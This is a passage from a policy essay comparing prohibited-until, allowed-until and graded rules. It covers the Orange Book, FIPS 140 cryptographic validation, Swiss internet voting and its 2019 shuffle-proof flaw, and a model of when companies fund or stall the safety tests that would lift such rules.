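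MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proof and evaluation took so long that certified products were expensive and out of date. Buyers chose ordinary products instead, which kept the market for certified ones small and their price high. The government could have broken the circle by buying only certified products, but agencies would ask for strong security and then waive or weaken the requirement. A prohibited-until rule gives manufacturers little reason to invest if they expect the customer to make an exception.

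Manufacturers also found the standard stricter in practice than they had expected. A draft had named IBM's RACF security software as a candidate for C2, but evaluators gave it only C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not stop new files from exposing deleted data. Lipner accepts that IBM should have foreseen this problem from the text. But evaluators also began to demand extensive design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the written documentation requirements for those products were minimal. In 1988 one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators may have needed the documents to understand the products, but manufacturers could not plan for requirements that depended on evaluators' judgment.

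### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy seems to have increased the supply of certified products, though somewhat late. Evaluators completed 6 evaluations across all classes in 1992 and 17 in 1994, the busiest year. Most manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so agencies would have struggled to buy one without a C2 rating.

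The Orange Book intended C2 to be a first step towards the higher classes, but few manufacturers went on to B2 or above. A C2 rating could also apply to a configuration that hardly anyone would want to use. In 1996, the C2 rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to computers with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled.

An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. By then, independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial software, and certified products fared no better under attack than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and switched to testing particular features.

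Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, though it made manufacturers pay more attention to security. He cancelled one of the main A1 projects, so he is hardly neutral, but Honeywell's sales support his view of the market.

### Why unvalidated encryption counts as no protection

A narrower certification, under Federal Information Processing Standard 140 (FIPS 140), has lasted much longer. It covers cryptographic modules, which are defined pieces of hardware or software that perform tasks such as encrypting data, creating keys and signing documents. A module might be a software library, a chip in a hard drive or part of a postage meter.

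The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) founded the validation programme with Canada in 1995. A manufacturer pays an accredited private laboratory to test its module, and the laboratory sends a report to the programme. American and Canadian officials review the report and issue the certificate. An American federal agency that needs encryption must use a validated module. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted by any other module counts as "unprotected plaintext".

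Good encryption still works without a certificate, but a buyer cannot easily tell it from bad encryption, since the output of both can look like random characters. The rule saves each agency from judging every seller's claims. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) is mostly critical of the programme but credits it with killing off "a generation of snake-oil crypto".

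FIPS 140 prohibits the use of cryptographic modules until they pass tests, and those tests already exist. A laboratory can give an encryption algorithm a known input and check whether it produces the right output. The main difficulty has been finding enough people to test the modules and review the reports.

### The queue for certificates

NIST began accepting submissions under a new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, on 22 September 2020. Five days earlier, NIST had warned of a "significant backlog" in the validation process. Certificates under the old version, FIPS 140-2, were to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026.

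In June 2024, while the backlog persisted, NIST introduced interim validations for modules submitted before 2024. An interim certificate lasts two years instead of five. NIST says this option has greatly sped up its work, but manufacturers that used it will need a new certificate sooner, so NIST has only postponed some of the work.

The wait could still be long after that. *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from the tracking website sec-certs, shows that an Intel module joined the list by June 2025, waited 250 days for its review to begin, and reached the final stage in May 2026, after at least 341 days. That total excludes time at the laboratory. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) lists 233 modules under test in June.

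By 30 November 2026, the wait for a first review appears to have become much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules, of which only 13 were waiting for a review to begin. Nine had been waiting for less than five weeks. The other four had been waiting since 2025, but a review cannot start until the laboratory pays NIST's fee, so the government may not have caused that delay. About 50 modules were waiting for laboratories to respond to reviewers' comments, a wait that more government reviewers would not directly shorten.

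Automation has helped most with tests that have a right answer. NIST's server can send test inputs for an algorithm and check the results, but people still have to review the rest of the module. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reports that a new version of the cryptographic module for the Go programming language already had its algorithm certificate, while an earlier version had been in full review since December. NIST expects to reduce the backlog by automating the processing of reports in a standard format.

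The September 2026 date held. According to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), agencies should not buy modules on the historical list for new systems, but they may keep using ones they already have if they judge the risk acceptable. This probably made the date easier to keep, because a delay in certification could cost a manufacturer sales without forcing an agency to switch off its computers.

### How a security patch can invalidate a certificate

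A FIPS 140 certificate applies to an exact version of a module. If researchers find a flaw that lets an attacker steal keys, and the manufacturer fixes it within a week, the corrected module is a new version and may have no valid certificate until the programme approves the change. Until then, an agency can use the certified version, which it knows is unsafe, or the corrected one, which the government officially treats as providing no protection.

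The rule has a reasonable purpose, because a small change to encryption software can introduce a serious new flaw. But it favors a known flaw over an untested correction, even though the correction is often the better choice. A better rule would allow urgent corrections for a limited time while the laboratory checked them.

A certificate also covers less than buyers may assume. NIST gives no assurance that a product uses its validated module correctly. 808bits lists several validated products with serious flaws. One is a YubiKey, a small device for logging in securely, whose flaw came from the self-tests that FIPS required.

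The list of acceptable algorithms also has to change when old methods become weak or better ones replace them. Manufacturers had until the end of 2020 to submit modules that used certain older methods for agreeing on keys, and NIST moved the certificates of affected modules to the historical list in July 2022. NIST's *Archived Notices* show that in 2017 it postponed a requirement on key establishment because its guidelines did not yet include some widely used methods.

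### Who gained and who paid

The laboratories gained steady income, since manufacturers must hire one to get a new certificate and may have to do so again when they change the module. Established manufacturers gained some protection from competition, because a large company can spread the costs of certification over many sales and plan for a long wait, while a start-up with better encryption may run out of money before it can sell to its first federal agency. From October 2018, NIST charged $8,000 to $10,000 to review a new module, on top of the laboratory's fee.

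Sharing modules reduces this advantage. A small company can build another firm's validated module into its product if it does not change the module. The organisation behind OpenSSL, a free and widely used cryptographic library, also lets vendors obtain a certificate in their own name for its unchanged module.

Manufacturers pay for FIPS testing at first, but they can pass much of the cost on to agencies through higher prices. Agencies also have to keep using older products while new ones wait for approval. Under the Orange Book, manufacturers and taxpayers spent heavily on evaluations and research, much of it on security features that few customers wanted.

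### Post-quantum deadlines

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect much of the world's internet traffic. NIST has standardised replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. In October 2026 it published its plan for the change, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030.

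Federal agencies need validated versions of the replacements, but few exist. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, and 14 covered ML-DSA. OpenSSL released both algorithms in April 2025 but did not get a certificate for them until November 2026, about 19 months later. With the same delay, a module released in June 2029 would get its certificate in January 2031, after the 2030 date. Manufacturers would then have to add it to their products and test them.

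Browsers already use post-quantum methods to agree on keys. A federal agency waiting for a certificate may therefore have weaker protection against future quantum computers than an ordinary web user. This matters now because a spy can record encrypted messages and decrypt them once a suitable quantum computer exists.

According to Ivezic, the plan offers a partial solution by confirming a route to FIPS 140 validation for hybrid key exchange. A hybrid combines an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both. Agencies can then protect themselves against quantum computers without relying entirely on newer algorithms.

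The supply of validated modules is growing quickly. Six of the eight software certificates that Hurst lists for ML-DSA date from November 2026. Products already in use may be harder to fix, because some manufacturers build the cryptographic library into the program. An agency then cannot replace the library and has to wait for a new version from the manufacturer, which might prefer to sell it a new product.

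## Swiss internet voting: more voters allowed as cryptographic proofs improve

From 2013, a Swiss canton (one of the country's 26 member states) could let more of its people vote online as its voting system gave better proof that it had counted their votes correctly. This rule was more gradual than FIPS 140, under which an encryption module without a certificate counts as no protection at all.

Internet voting trials began in 2004. By 2022, 15 cantons had held more than 300 of them, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022), an explanatory report by the office that authorises each online vote. All of these cantons let Swiss citizens living abroad, whose postal votes often arrive late, vote online. Some also let a few residents do so.

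The table compares the limits in the 2013 rules with those that replaced them.

| What people can check | Share of a canton's electorate, 2013 rules | Share since July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither individual votes nor the count | 30% | None |
| Voters can check their own votes | 50% | None |
| Voters can check their own votes, and auditors can check the count | Everyone | 30% |

A national limit of 10 percent accompanied the lowest level, and the 2022 rules kept it. None of these limits counts voters abroad.

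A cap reduces the damage an attacker can do but does not eliminate it. Suppose 10 percent of a country's votes arrive online and an attacker reverses one in ten of them, or 1 percent of all votes. Each reversal takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap between them moves by two percentage points, enough to overturn a result of 50.9 to 49.1.

The trials stayed well below the national limit. Up to 2022, the share of Switzerland's resident voters allowed to vote online was highest in February 2019, at just under 2.5 percent. No canton had met the requirements for offering online voting to more than 30 percent of its own electorate.

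### Checking a vote with return codes

Individual verifiability means voters can check that the system recorded their votes as they cast them. Swiss Post, the national postal company, offered this through return codes. Before a vote, each voter receives a sheet by post with a different secret code for each possible answer.

Suppose Anna's sheet lists 4821 for yes, 7350 for no and 1196 for a blank vote. She votes yes on her laptop, and the servers send back the code for the vote they received. If malware on the laptop has changed her vote to no, the servers send 7350. To hide the change, the malware would have to display 4821, but it has no access to her sheet, and a guess would be right only about once in 10,000 tries. Anna confirms her vote only if the code she sees matches the one listed for yes.

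This works only if enough voters compare the codes. If malware altered 1,000 votes and one voter in ten checked, about 100 people would notice, which should be enough to start an investigation. Voters also have to trust the printing office. Anyone who stole its list of codes could show Anna the code she expected, whatever vote the servers had recorded.

### Checking the count with a verified shuffle

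A return code shows that Anna's vote reached the servers, but not that they counted it. Decrypting her vote directly and showing it to an auditor would reveal how she voted. So before decryption, several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes and change their encryption so that they look different. Nobody can then link a decrypted vote to a voter.

But someone who controlled a server could replace some votes during the shuffle. Each server therefore has to prove mathematically that the same votes came out as went in, without revealing their new order.

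In a simplified example, each number stands for a choice, and the votes are 2, 2, 3 and 7. Once the server has fixed its new order, it receives a random weight for each vote, say 5, 1, 8 and 4. The weighted total is 2×5 + 2×1 + 3×8 + 7×4 = 64. If the server reorders the votes as 3, 7, 2 and 2 and moves the weights with them, the total is still 64. If someone changes a vote, the total will almost certainly change. The real proof uses multiplication and works on encrypted votes, so auditors can check the total without reading any vote.

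Publishing the weights in their new order would reveal the shuffle, so the server publishes a commitment to them instead. Nobody can read the weights from the commitment, and the server should be unable to change them later. The server then proves that the committed weights are the original ones in some order and that they give the right total.

A system is completely verifiable if it offers both kinds of check. The ordinance from the Federal Chancellery (2022) requires that these checks together expose any tampering that would make the result wrong, without revealing how anyone voted. The Swiss version assumes that at least one of the servers is honest, whereas cryptographers usually require a proof that holds even if every server is dishonest.

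### The flaw in the shuffle proof

By 2019 Swiss Post wanted permission to offer all voters a new system built by the company Scytl. The rules required it to publish the source code of a completely verifiable system. Swiss Post also invited hackers to attack the new system from 25 February to 24 March.

*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 12 March 2019) showed that someone who controlled a server could change votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found the same flaw independently.

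The problem was in the commitments. To commit to a number *a*, a server picks a secret random number *r* and publishes

*H*<sup>*r*</sup> × *G*<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *H* and *G* are fixed numbers in a kind of arithmetic where it is easy to raise a number to a power but practically impossible to work out which power someone used. The commitment is binding as long as nobody knows the number *e* for which *G* = *H*<sup>*e*</sup>. Anyone who knows *e* can claim that the commitment contains *b* instead of *a* by replacing *r* with *r* + *e*(*a* − *b*).

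Suppose *e* is 3 and the server commits to a weight of 1 using *r* = 10. It publishes *H*<sup>10</sup> × *G*<sup>1</sup>, which equals *H*<sup>13</sup>. But *H*<sup>13</sup> × *G*<sup>0</sup> also equals *H*<sup>13</sup>, so the server can later treat the weight as 0.

This lets an attacker change a vote without being detected. Suppose the attacker changes the votes from 2, 2, 3 and 7 to 2, 3, 3 and 7. With the honest weights of 5, 1, 8 and 4, the weighted total rises from 64 to 65, and the proof should fail. The attacker uses the honest weights to prove that they are the original ones, then treats the same commitments as 6, 0, 8 and 4 to prove the total. The altered vote now has a weight of 0 and the remaining vote for 2 has the combined weight of both, so the total is 2×6 + 3×0 + 3×8 + 7×4 = 64. Lewis and colleagues published a false proof for exactly these votes, and the system's own software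 accepted it.

Nobody should have been able to learn *e*. But Scytl's software calculated *H* and *G* from random exponents, so each server briefly held the information needed to work out *e*. Security depended on the server erasing those exponents, and auditors had no way to check that it had. It was fairly simple to repair this by calculating *H* and *G* with a public formula that anyone can repeat and that does not reveal *e*.

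Besides control of a server, one version of the attack required knowing the random numbers that voters' devices had used to encrypt their votes, which an attacker might have obtained by infecting the devices with malware. Another version didn't require those numbers but worked only if the system represented candidates in certain ways. These obstacles are less reassuring than they seem, because the system was supposed to protect votes even on infected devices. Lewis and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had introduced the flaw deliberately.

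### Why certification missed it

Scytl had a formal proof that its system was secure, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to doubt its reasoning. But the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound and did not cover how the software generated *H* and *G*. As with Claude's proofs about code, the conclusion depended on the assumptions being true.

Accredited outside bodies had also examined Swiss e-voting systems. The cantons were responsible for arranging this certification, either themselves or through the system's operator. The Federal Chancellery later concluded that the arrangement had been ineffective, because independent researchers had found significant flaws in the published code that earlier evaluations and certifications missed.

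*How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes further flaws. Malware could submit a nonsense vote and still obtain the code the voter expected. The voter would think the vote had been cast correctly, but the system would later treat it as invalid. One of the weaknesses they found also affected an older version of the system, which four cantons had used since 2016 and which was certified for up to half of voters.

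Haines and colleagues credit these discoveries to the Swiss rule that anyone may examine the code and publish studies of it. But Swiss Post's own terms required participants in the official test to wait 45 days after their last exchange with the system's owners before publishing a vulnerability. Lewis and colleagues never enrolled in the test and instead used a copy of the code that was circulating online.

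On 29 March the Federal Chancellery announced in its *Media releases* that Swiss Post's system would be unavailable for the May vote and that the Chancellery would review its licensing and certification procedures. In June the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, shelved its plan to make online voting a regular option. By the middle of the year, Swiss Post and the canton of Geneva, which ran the only other system, had withdrawn their systems. Switzerland then had no internet voting for four years.

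### Lower caps and more scrutiny

The rules that took effect in July 2022 allow only completely verifiable systems. The Federal Chancellery, rather than the cantons or the operator, now commissions most of the examinations. Under its ordinance (Federal Chancellery, 2022), these cover the cryptography, the software, and the infrastructure's security and resistance to intruders. The source code must be public from the start, and a bug bounty programme must pay outsiders for useful reports of flaws.

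In their first reports, in April 2022, the examiners found Swiss Post's new system much better but still in need of substantial work. In March 2023 the Federal Council licensed trials in Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau, and voters used the system that June. Graubünden joined in 2024. A licence covers several votes, but the Chancellery must also authorise each one, so it can block internet voting in the next vote without ending the programme.

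The new rules limited completely verifiable systems to 30 percent of a canton's voters, whereas the old rules would have opened them to everyone. This was reasonable after 2019, when a system presented as completely verifiable turned out not to be. But technical achievements also no longer raise the caps by themselves, so Swiss Post could greatly improve its cryptography and still not be allowed more voters. The Chancellery can propose higher caps after considering how cantons use online voting, the political environment, the stability of the trials and public trust. In the short run the change probably mattered little, because no canton had qualified for more than 30 percent under the old rules either.

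The Chancellery can also exempt a canton from individual requirements in exceptional cases. The Federal Chancellery's *Catalogue of measures by the Confederation and cantons* (2023) requires the canton to justify the exemption, describe any substitute measures and explain how it will fix the problem. The remaining risk must still be low enough. Requiring a plan to fix the problem makes this waiver more careful than many.

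The system still depends on at least one of four control components, the servers that check one another, working correctly. That is much safer to assume if different people build and run the components than if a single company runs the same faulty program on all four. Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026) reports that Swisscom, a telecommunications company, will take over part of the system's operation from 2028. This could make the components more independent if Swisscom runs some of them.

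Hackers still test the system every year. In 2026 they reported six vulnerabilities, none critical, and earned 38,000 Swiss francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). One of the six was high-risk, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026). These tests are better evidence than a certificate from a laboratory that the operator has hired, though a hostile government could spend far more than 38,000 francs looking for flaws.

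### Basel loses 2,048 votes

On 8 March 2026, officials in Basel-Stadt could not open their electronic ballot box. They tried three USB sticks with the correct code, but none worked, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). The official result, Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026), lists 2,048 electronic votes as unreadable and uncounted.

The Basel authorities blamed their own access to the system, and the Chancellery said that the e-voting system and the encrypted votes were unaffected. That distinction probably meant little to the voters, whose votes could not be counted. The votes were encrypted to keep officials from reading them too early, and the officials had lost the means to decrypt them. Complete verifiability helps people detect altered votes, but it does not help officials recover votes they cannot decrypt.

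The caps offered no protection either, because they do not apply to citizens abroad or voters with disabilities. In Basel, about 10,300 citizens abroad and 30 voters with disabilities could vote online. Because Basel had offered online voting to so few people, the loss was too small to change the results. Balthasar Glättli, a Green member of parliament, said a very close vote would have had to be repeated. Franz Grüter of the Swiss People's Party, a long-standing opponent, called for an end to the project. Prosecutors opened an investigation into possible electoral fraud, Swissinfo reports.

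The Chancellery saw no concrete reason to question further trials. In April, after St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau had reviewed their procedures and added safeguards, it authorised them to use the system in June. Other cantons still want to join. Neuchâtel planned to start in November 2026 if it got federal approval, according to Netzwoche's *Neuenburg plant E-Voting-Comeback* (2026). Geneva hopes to hold its first online votes in June 2027, this time with Swiss Post's system, according to Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026).

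### The American advice to wait

The US National Academies' *Securing the Vote* (2018) took a much simpler position. It warned that malware could prevent a system from recording a vote as the voter intended, and recommended that nobody return marked ballots over the internet until there were "very robust guarantees of security and verifiability" (as quoted by the election technology monitor Verified Voting, 2024). The National Academies' *New Report Identifies Steps to Secure Americans’ Votes* (2018) said no existing technology could provide such guarantees and called for paper ballots in all American elections by 2020.

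The recommendation would prohibit internet voting until it is robust enough, but it sets no intermediate steps, doesn't say how to measure robustness and names no one to certify it. It treats a system with return codes, which can expose malware on a voter's laptop, the same as an emailed ballot, which cannot. A company that developed a partial solution would therefore gain nothing. But the recommendation also keeps voters from having to rely on such a solution, and the Swiss discoveries a few months later made its caution look wise.

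This was only advice, and some American legislators have been willing to proceed without the guarantees. In February 2026 the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, opposed a Maryland bill to allow online ballot return in municipal elections.

### What the steps achieved and what they cost

Because Switzerland allowed more voters to use internet voting as the cryptographic proofs improved, Swiss Post had a reason to build a completely verifiable system and publish its code. Researchers then found flaws in the system before it could reach every voter. Swiss Post might never have built it if internet voting had been banned outright, and might have kept the code secret if permission had come without conditions.

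But the 2013 rules required public code only at the top level, so the older version ran in binding votes for about three years with a weakness that outsiders found only when they examined its successor. A graded rule can sensibly start with fewer people, but starting with less scrutiny is much harder to defend. The 2022 rules correct this mistake by requiring the same openness regardless of how many residents vote online.

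The redesign was not especially expensive. The Federal Chancellery expected it to cost the cantons and the federal government roughly 6 to 7 million francs, plus about 1 million a year in extra running costs, though a few cantons would pay most of this. The Chancellery gave no separate figure for Swiss Post's spending.

The loss of competition may matter more. SwissCommunity, a publication for citizens abroad, described three Swiss systems in 2015, and by 2022 Swiss Post was the only provider. Demanding standards and a small market probably contributed. The Chancellery would now find it harder to reject Swiss Post's system because it has no alternative to offer.

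Internet voting still has limited benefits for voters abroad. They can return their votes instantly, but the codes that protect those votes have to be sent on paper by post and often arrive too late.

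## What the cases share, and who gains from funding or stalling the research

The table compares the main cases. Years run from the adoption of a condition until somebody met, dropped or replaced it.

| Case | Rule type | Milestone | Certifier | Who did or paid for the research | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Prohibited-until | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | None named | Nobody assigned | 1, open | No government has adopted it |
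| Anthropic's pause promise | Prohibited-until | Adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic | 2½ | Dropped |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Participation | None | Energy Department | Government | Pending | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Allowed-until | A licensed verifier | Commerce Department | Would-be verifiers | Pending | Not law |
| California car exhausts | Allowed-until | Two working devices | State board | Outside firms and carmakers | 4 | Met |
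| EU cosmetics | Allowed-until, then fixed dates | Tests without animals | European Commission | Taxpayers and industry | 20 | Full ban began with tests missing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Allowed-until proposed, fixed dates adopted | Technical standards | European Commission | Standards committees | Open | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Recombinant DNA | Prohibited-until | Survival below 1 in 10<sup>8</sup> | NIH | Biologists with federal grants | 2½ | Met, then relaxed |
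| California nuclear plants | Prohibited-until | Proven waste disposal | Federal agency and state commission | Utilities, through a federal fee | 50, open | Ban remains |
| Proof that drugs work | Prohibited-until for new drugs | Controlled trials | FDA | Drug companies | 8 to define the trials | Became routine |
| Synthetic generic Premarin | Prohibited-until | List of active ingredients | FDA | Mostly the original maker | 28 | Bypassed by a natural copy |
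| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited-until, with waivers | "Sufficient confidence" | Pentagon officials | Pentagon | 14, open | Little sign that the review stops weapons |
| Orange Book, class A1 | Prohibited-until, often waived | Verified design | NSA centre | Manufacturers and taxpayers | About 15 | Four evaluations, then replaced |
| Swiss internet voting | Graded | Cryptographic proofs | Federal Chancellery | Swiss Post and its suppliers | 13, open | Trials under a 30% cap |

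Biologists and exhaust engineers both had numerical targets, and both met their conditions within about four years. The targets may not be why they succeeded. Officials could set them partly because scientists already knew what to measure, so the problems were easier to begin with.

Control over the research also seems to matter, as the contrast between the biologists and California's utilities suggests. But even a company that can do the research may not want it to succeed, depending largely on the type of rule.

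### What a faster test is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that Steward, the AI agent that runs a town's waterworks, would earn its maker *V* = $100 million a year for as long as it stays on sale. The maker discounts future income at a rate of *r* = 0.1 a year, so if that income were permanent, it would be worth *V*/*r*, or $1 billion, today. Once a test exists, Steward has a chance *q* = 0.5 of passing it.

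Researchers find the test at a rate of *p* a year, which makes the average wait 1/*p* years. That is 20 years if *p* is 0.05 and 5 years if *p* is 0.20. A dollar received after *t* years is worth e<sup>−*rt*</sup> today, and averaging this over every time at which the test might arrive gives a discount factor of

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *p* e<sup>−*pt*</sup> e<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t* = *p*/(*r* + *p*)

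The factor is one-third for the slow search and two-thirds for the fast one.

Under a prohibited-until rule, the maker earns nothing until the test arrives, and then has an even chance of getting the $1 billion. Its prospects are worth

*q* × (*V*/*r*) × *p*/(*r* + *p*)

This comes to about $167 million with the slow search and $333 million with the fast one. The maker would therefore pay up to the difference, about $167 million, for research that speeds up the search this much.

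Under an allowed-until rule, the maker is already selling Steward and must withdraw it if it fails. Its prospects are worth

(*V*/*r*) × [1 − (1 − *q*) × *p*/(*r* + *p*)]

Now the faster search reduces the value from $833 million to $667 million. The same research costs the maker $167 million, so the maker would pay up to that much to prevent it.

| Situation | Slow search | Fast search | Change |
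|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited-until | $167m | $333m | +$167m |
| Prohibited-until, with a 50% chance that the regulator raises a met standard | $83m | $167m | +$83m |
| Allowed-until | $833m | $667m | −$167m |

The second row shows the effect of the regulator raising the standard after Steward has met it. If Steward remains barred as a result, the maker has paid for a test and has nothing to sell. A 50 percent chance of this halves the research's value to the maker.

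The gain under one rule equals the loss under the other only because *q* is 0.5. A maker that is 90 percent sure of passing gains $300 million from the faster search under a prohibited-until rule and loses only $33 million under an allowed-until rule. For a maker with a 10 percent chance of passing, the figures are reversed. An allowed-until rule therefore gives the companies least confident in their products the strongest reason to stall, and those are the companies a regulator would most like to test.

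Under a participation rule, the test cannot stop the sale, so the maker has little reason to fund or stall the test unless customers will see the result.

### Free riders and incumbents

Suppose four companies share the market under a prohibited-until rule, each with a product that would earn $25 million a year. The faster search is still worth $167 million to them together, but only about $42 million to each. If the research costs $100 million and everyone can use the result, no company will pay for it alone, although all four would gain by splitting the cost.

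*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the AI industry and finds a related problem. A company that supplies a language model to other businesses may invest too little in safety because those businesses do not fully pay it for the benefit they receive.

A joint research programme solves the free-rider problem of each company leaving the research to the others. Under an allowed-until rule, however, it may help companies stall the research instead. Stalling has the same free-rider problem, and a trade association that can coordinate research can also coordinate delay.

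A company whose product is already approved may want to stall the research even under a prohibited-until rule. Suppose an older control system for waterworks has been approved, and its maker would lose $40 million a year if Steward passed the test. Speeding up the search for the test would then cost that maker about $67 million. If Steward's maker also owned the older system, and Steward would replace $70 million of the maker's yearly income, the faster search would be worth $50 million to the maker instead of $167 million.

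Wyeth-Ayerst was in the incumbent's position with Premarin. The Pharma Letter reported in 1997 that some analysts thought the drug's market could reach $3 billion within five years. Any plausible research budget for identifying the active ingredients would have been far smaller.

### Research as a way to change the rule

So far a company's research has affected only when the test arrives. It can also affect how strict the regulator decides to be.

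Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, analysed an industry that chooses its research jointly and faces a regulator who cannot commit to a standard. If the regulator does not know what the industry could achieve, the industry has reason to invest too little, because successful research would show that a stricter standard is feasible and the regulator would then impose one. This is called the ratchet effect.

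Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, added competition. In his model, a regulator announces a standard, companies do research that makes it cheaper to meet, and the regulator then revises the standard based on what they find. A company that innovates will face a stricter standard, but so will its rivals. If they find it harder to comply, the innovator may gain overall.

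In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist did no research when the regulator could not commit, and the rule achieved 83 percent of the possible benefit to society. When the regulator could commit, the rule achieved 98 percent. When two companies competed, the lack of commitment hardly mattered, and the rule achieved 99 percent. Each company knew that if it held back, the other could innovate and raise its rival's costs. Puller warns that these results depend on the equations he chose.

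In the example, both companies also did less research as more of their technology leaked to each other, and they did none once 80 percent leaked. California's carmakers had agreed to license pollution-control patents to one another without royalties, which is close to complete leakage. On this theory, they would have had little reason to innovate even if nobody had conspired.

Puller suggests that joint research is less dangerous if the members can also work independently. The carmakers and oil refiners set up a joint project on cleaner petrol in 1989, but the oil company Unocal also ran its own research. In 1991 Unocal showed California's regulators that refiners could reduce emissions fairly cheaply by changing the fuel. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with a pending patent Unocal had not mentioned. Unocal announced the patent in 1995, and courts allowed it to collect 5.75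 cents a gallon from infringing refiners.

A company may fund research generously to get its own method written into law. In the petrol case, the public gained cleaner fuel but also paid for a standard that one supplier had helped to shape. An AI company with an expensive safety test could have the same motive, and the regulator might struggle to tell whether a cheaper test would be enough.

*For Safety or Profit?* (2019) describes the same tactic applied to a company's own products. It uses a formal model and data on health and safety standards to show how companies can obtain stricter standards by choosing what scientific information to supply. Premarin fits this pattern well. According to the FDA, its maker proposed as early as 1978 that any version of the drug should have to contain seven estrogens. The company then reduced the request to one additional estrogen, lost in 1982, and proposed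 a different one in 1994.

### Checking the model against the cases

The cosmetics rule before 2003 fits the simple model closely, because companies gained from every postponement. Drug companies are in a similar position after accelerated approval, since they can lose the permission they already have as a result of a confirmatory trial. *V* was small for the secure computer systems of the 1980s. Honeywell stopped paying for proofs because the top rating would hardly have enlarged its market.

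The carmakers' behaviour also fits the model, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The antitrust case ended in a settlement, and the plaintiffs in the later private lawsuits conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The model explains why the companies would have wanted to wait, but it cannot establish that they did anything to delay others.

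Outsiders have different incentives because they earn money from selling the method rather than from the permission to deploy. Many independent developers left the field after the carmakers adopted none of the four certified devices (Miller and Solomon, 2009, *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*). They said California's process was too unreliable to justify the investment. A rule that depends on outsiders may therefore work only once.

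A competitor inside the industry can have the same effect. American carmakers called one of California's later standards unrealistically expensive until Honda announced in 1995 that it could build a petrol engine that met the standard at a reasonable cost. Miller and Solomon report that the other manufacturers then suggested they would soon have comparable engines.

The model fails in several other cases, mostly because it assumes a profit-seeking company that cannot change the rule.

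Anthropic could change its own rule. A company that can easily revise a condition will weigh the cost of the research against the drawbacks of revising, mainly embarrassment. Anthropic did spend money on better classifiers, so the comparison does not always favour revising, but the model does not predict when it will.

States want a weapon for the advantage it gives them over an enemy, not to earn *V*. The department that wants the weapon also certifies it and can waive the review. A general who expects a waiver has no more reason to fund a test than a manufacturer who expects one.

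Campaigners may value the prohibition more than the safety milestone that would lift it. Many opponents of nuclear power would have lost something if engineers had solved the waste problem. Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence would be delighted by a convincing safety method, while others would look for a new objection. Both groups can sign the same statement.

Public funders have different motives. NIH wanted recombinant DNA research to continue, so it had a reason to fund the development of safer bacteria. Congress could stop funding the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain without forcing any reactors to close.

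A deeper problem is that money may not raise *p*. The model assumes that spending more speeds up the search, which was roughly true for exhaust devices and clinical trials. For a test of whether an AI model has hidden aims, nobody knows whether another $167 million would shorten the wait by fifteen years or not at all. A company facing a prohibited-until rule might then sensibly spend its money lobbying to end the rule, because it understands lobbying better than the research.

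### Learning or bad faith?

The goalposts moved in most of the cases, but not in the same way.

| What changed | Examples |
|---|---|
| The certifier raised the standard | Premarin in 1997; the period that Yucca Mountain's limits cover; Swiss caps on fully verifiable voting |
| The certifier lowered it | Recombinant DNA after 1978; Anthropic's security standard in 2025 |
| Officials defined vague words late | "Well-controlled" drug trials; what counted as "security relevant" in the Orange Book |
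| The date slipped | Cosmetics before 2003; the EU AI Act |
| Another condition replaced the original | Storage instead of disposal of nuclear waste in Kentucky; public participation instead of consensus on gene editing |

The Swiss change is the clearest case of learning. Researchers published a false proof that the voting system's software accepted, and anyone with the code could confirm this, so supporters of internet voting had to accept the finding as much as opponents did.

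The Premarin case is harder to judge. The finding about the third estrogen was real and surprised the FDA, which had rejected the maker's earlier request when the evidence was against it. A certifier that has ruled both ways on similar questions deserves some trust. But the maker, which benefited, had chosen which studies to pay for.

The people who relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA wanted to do the experiments those rules restricted. Experience supported their decision, but mostly after they had made it. That evidence would have been more convincing if they had said in advance which results would make them keep the rules.

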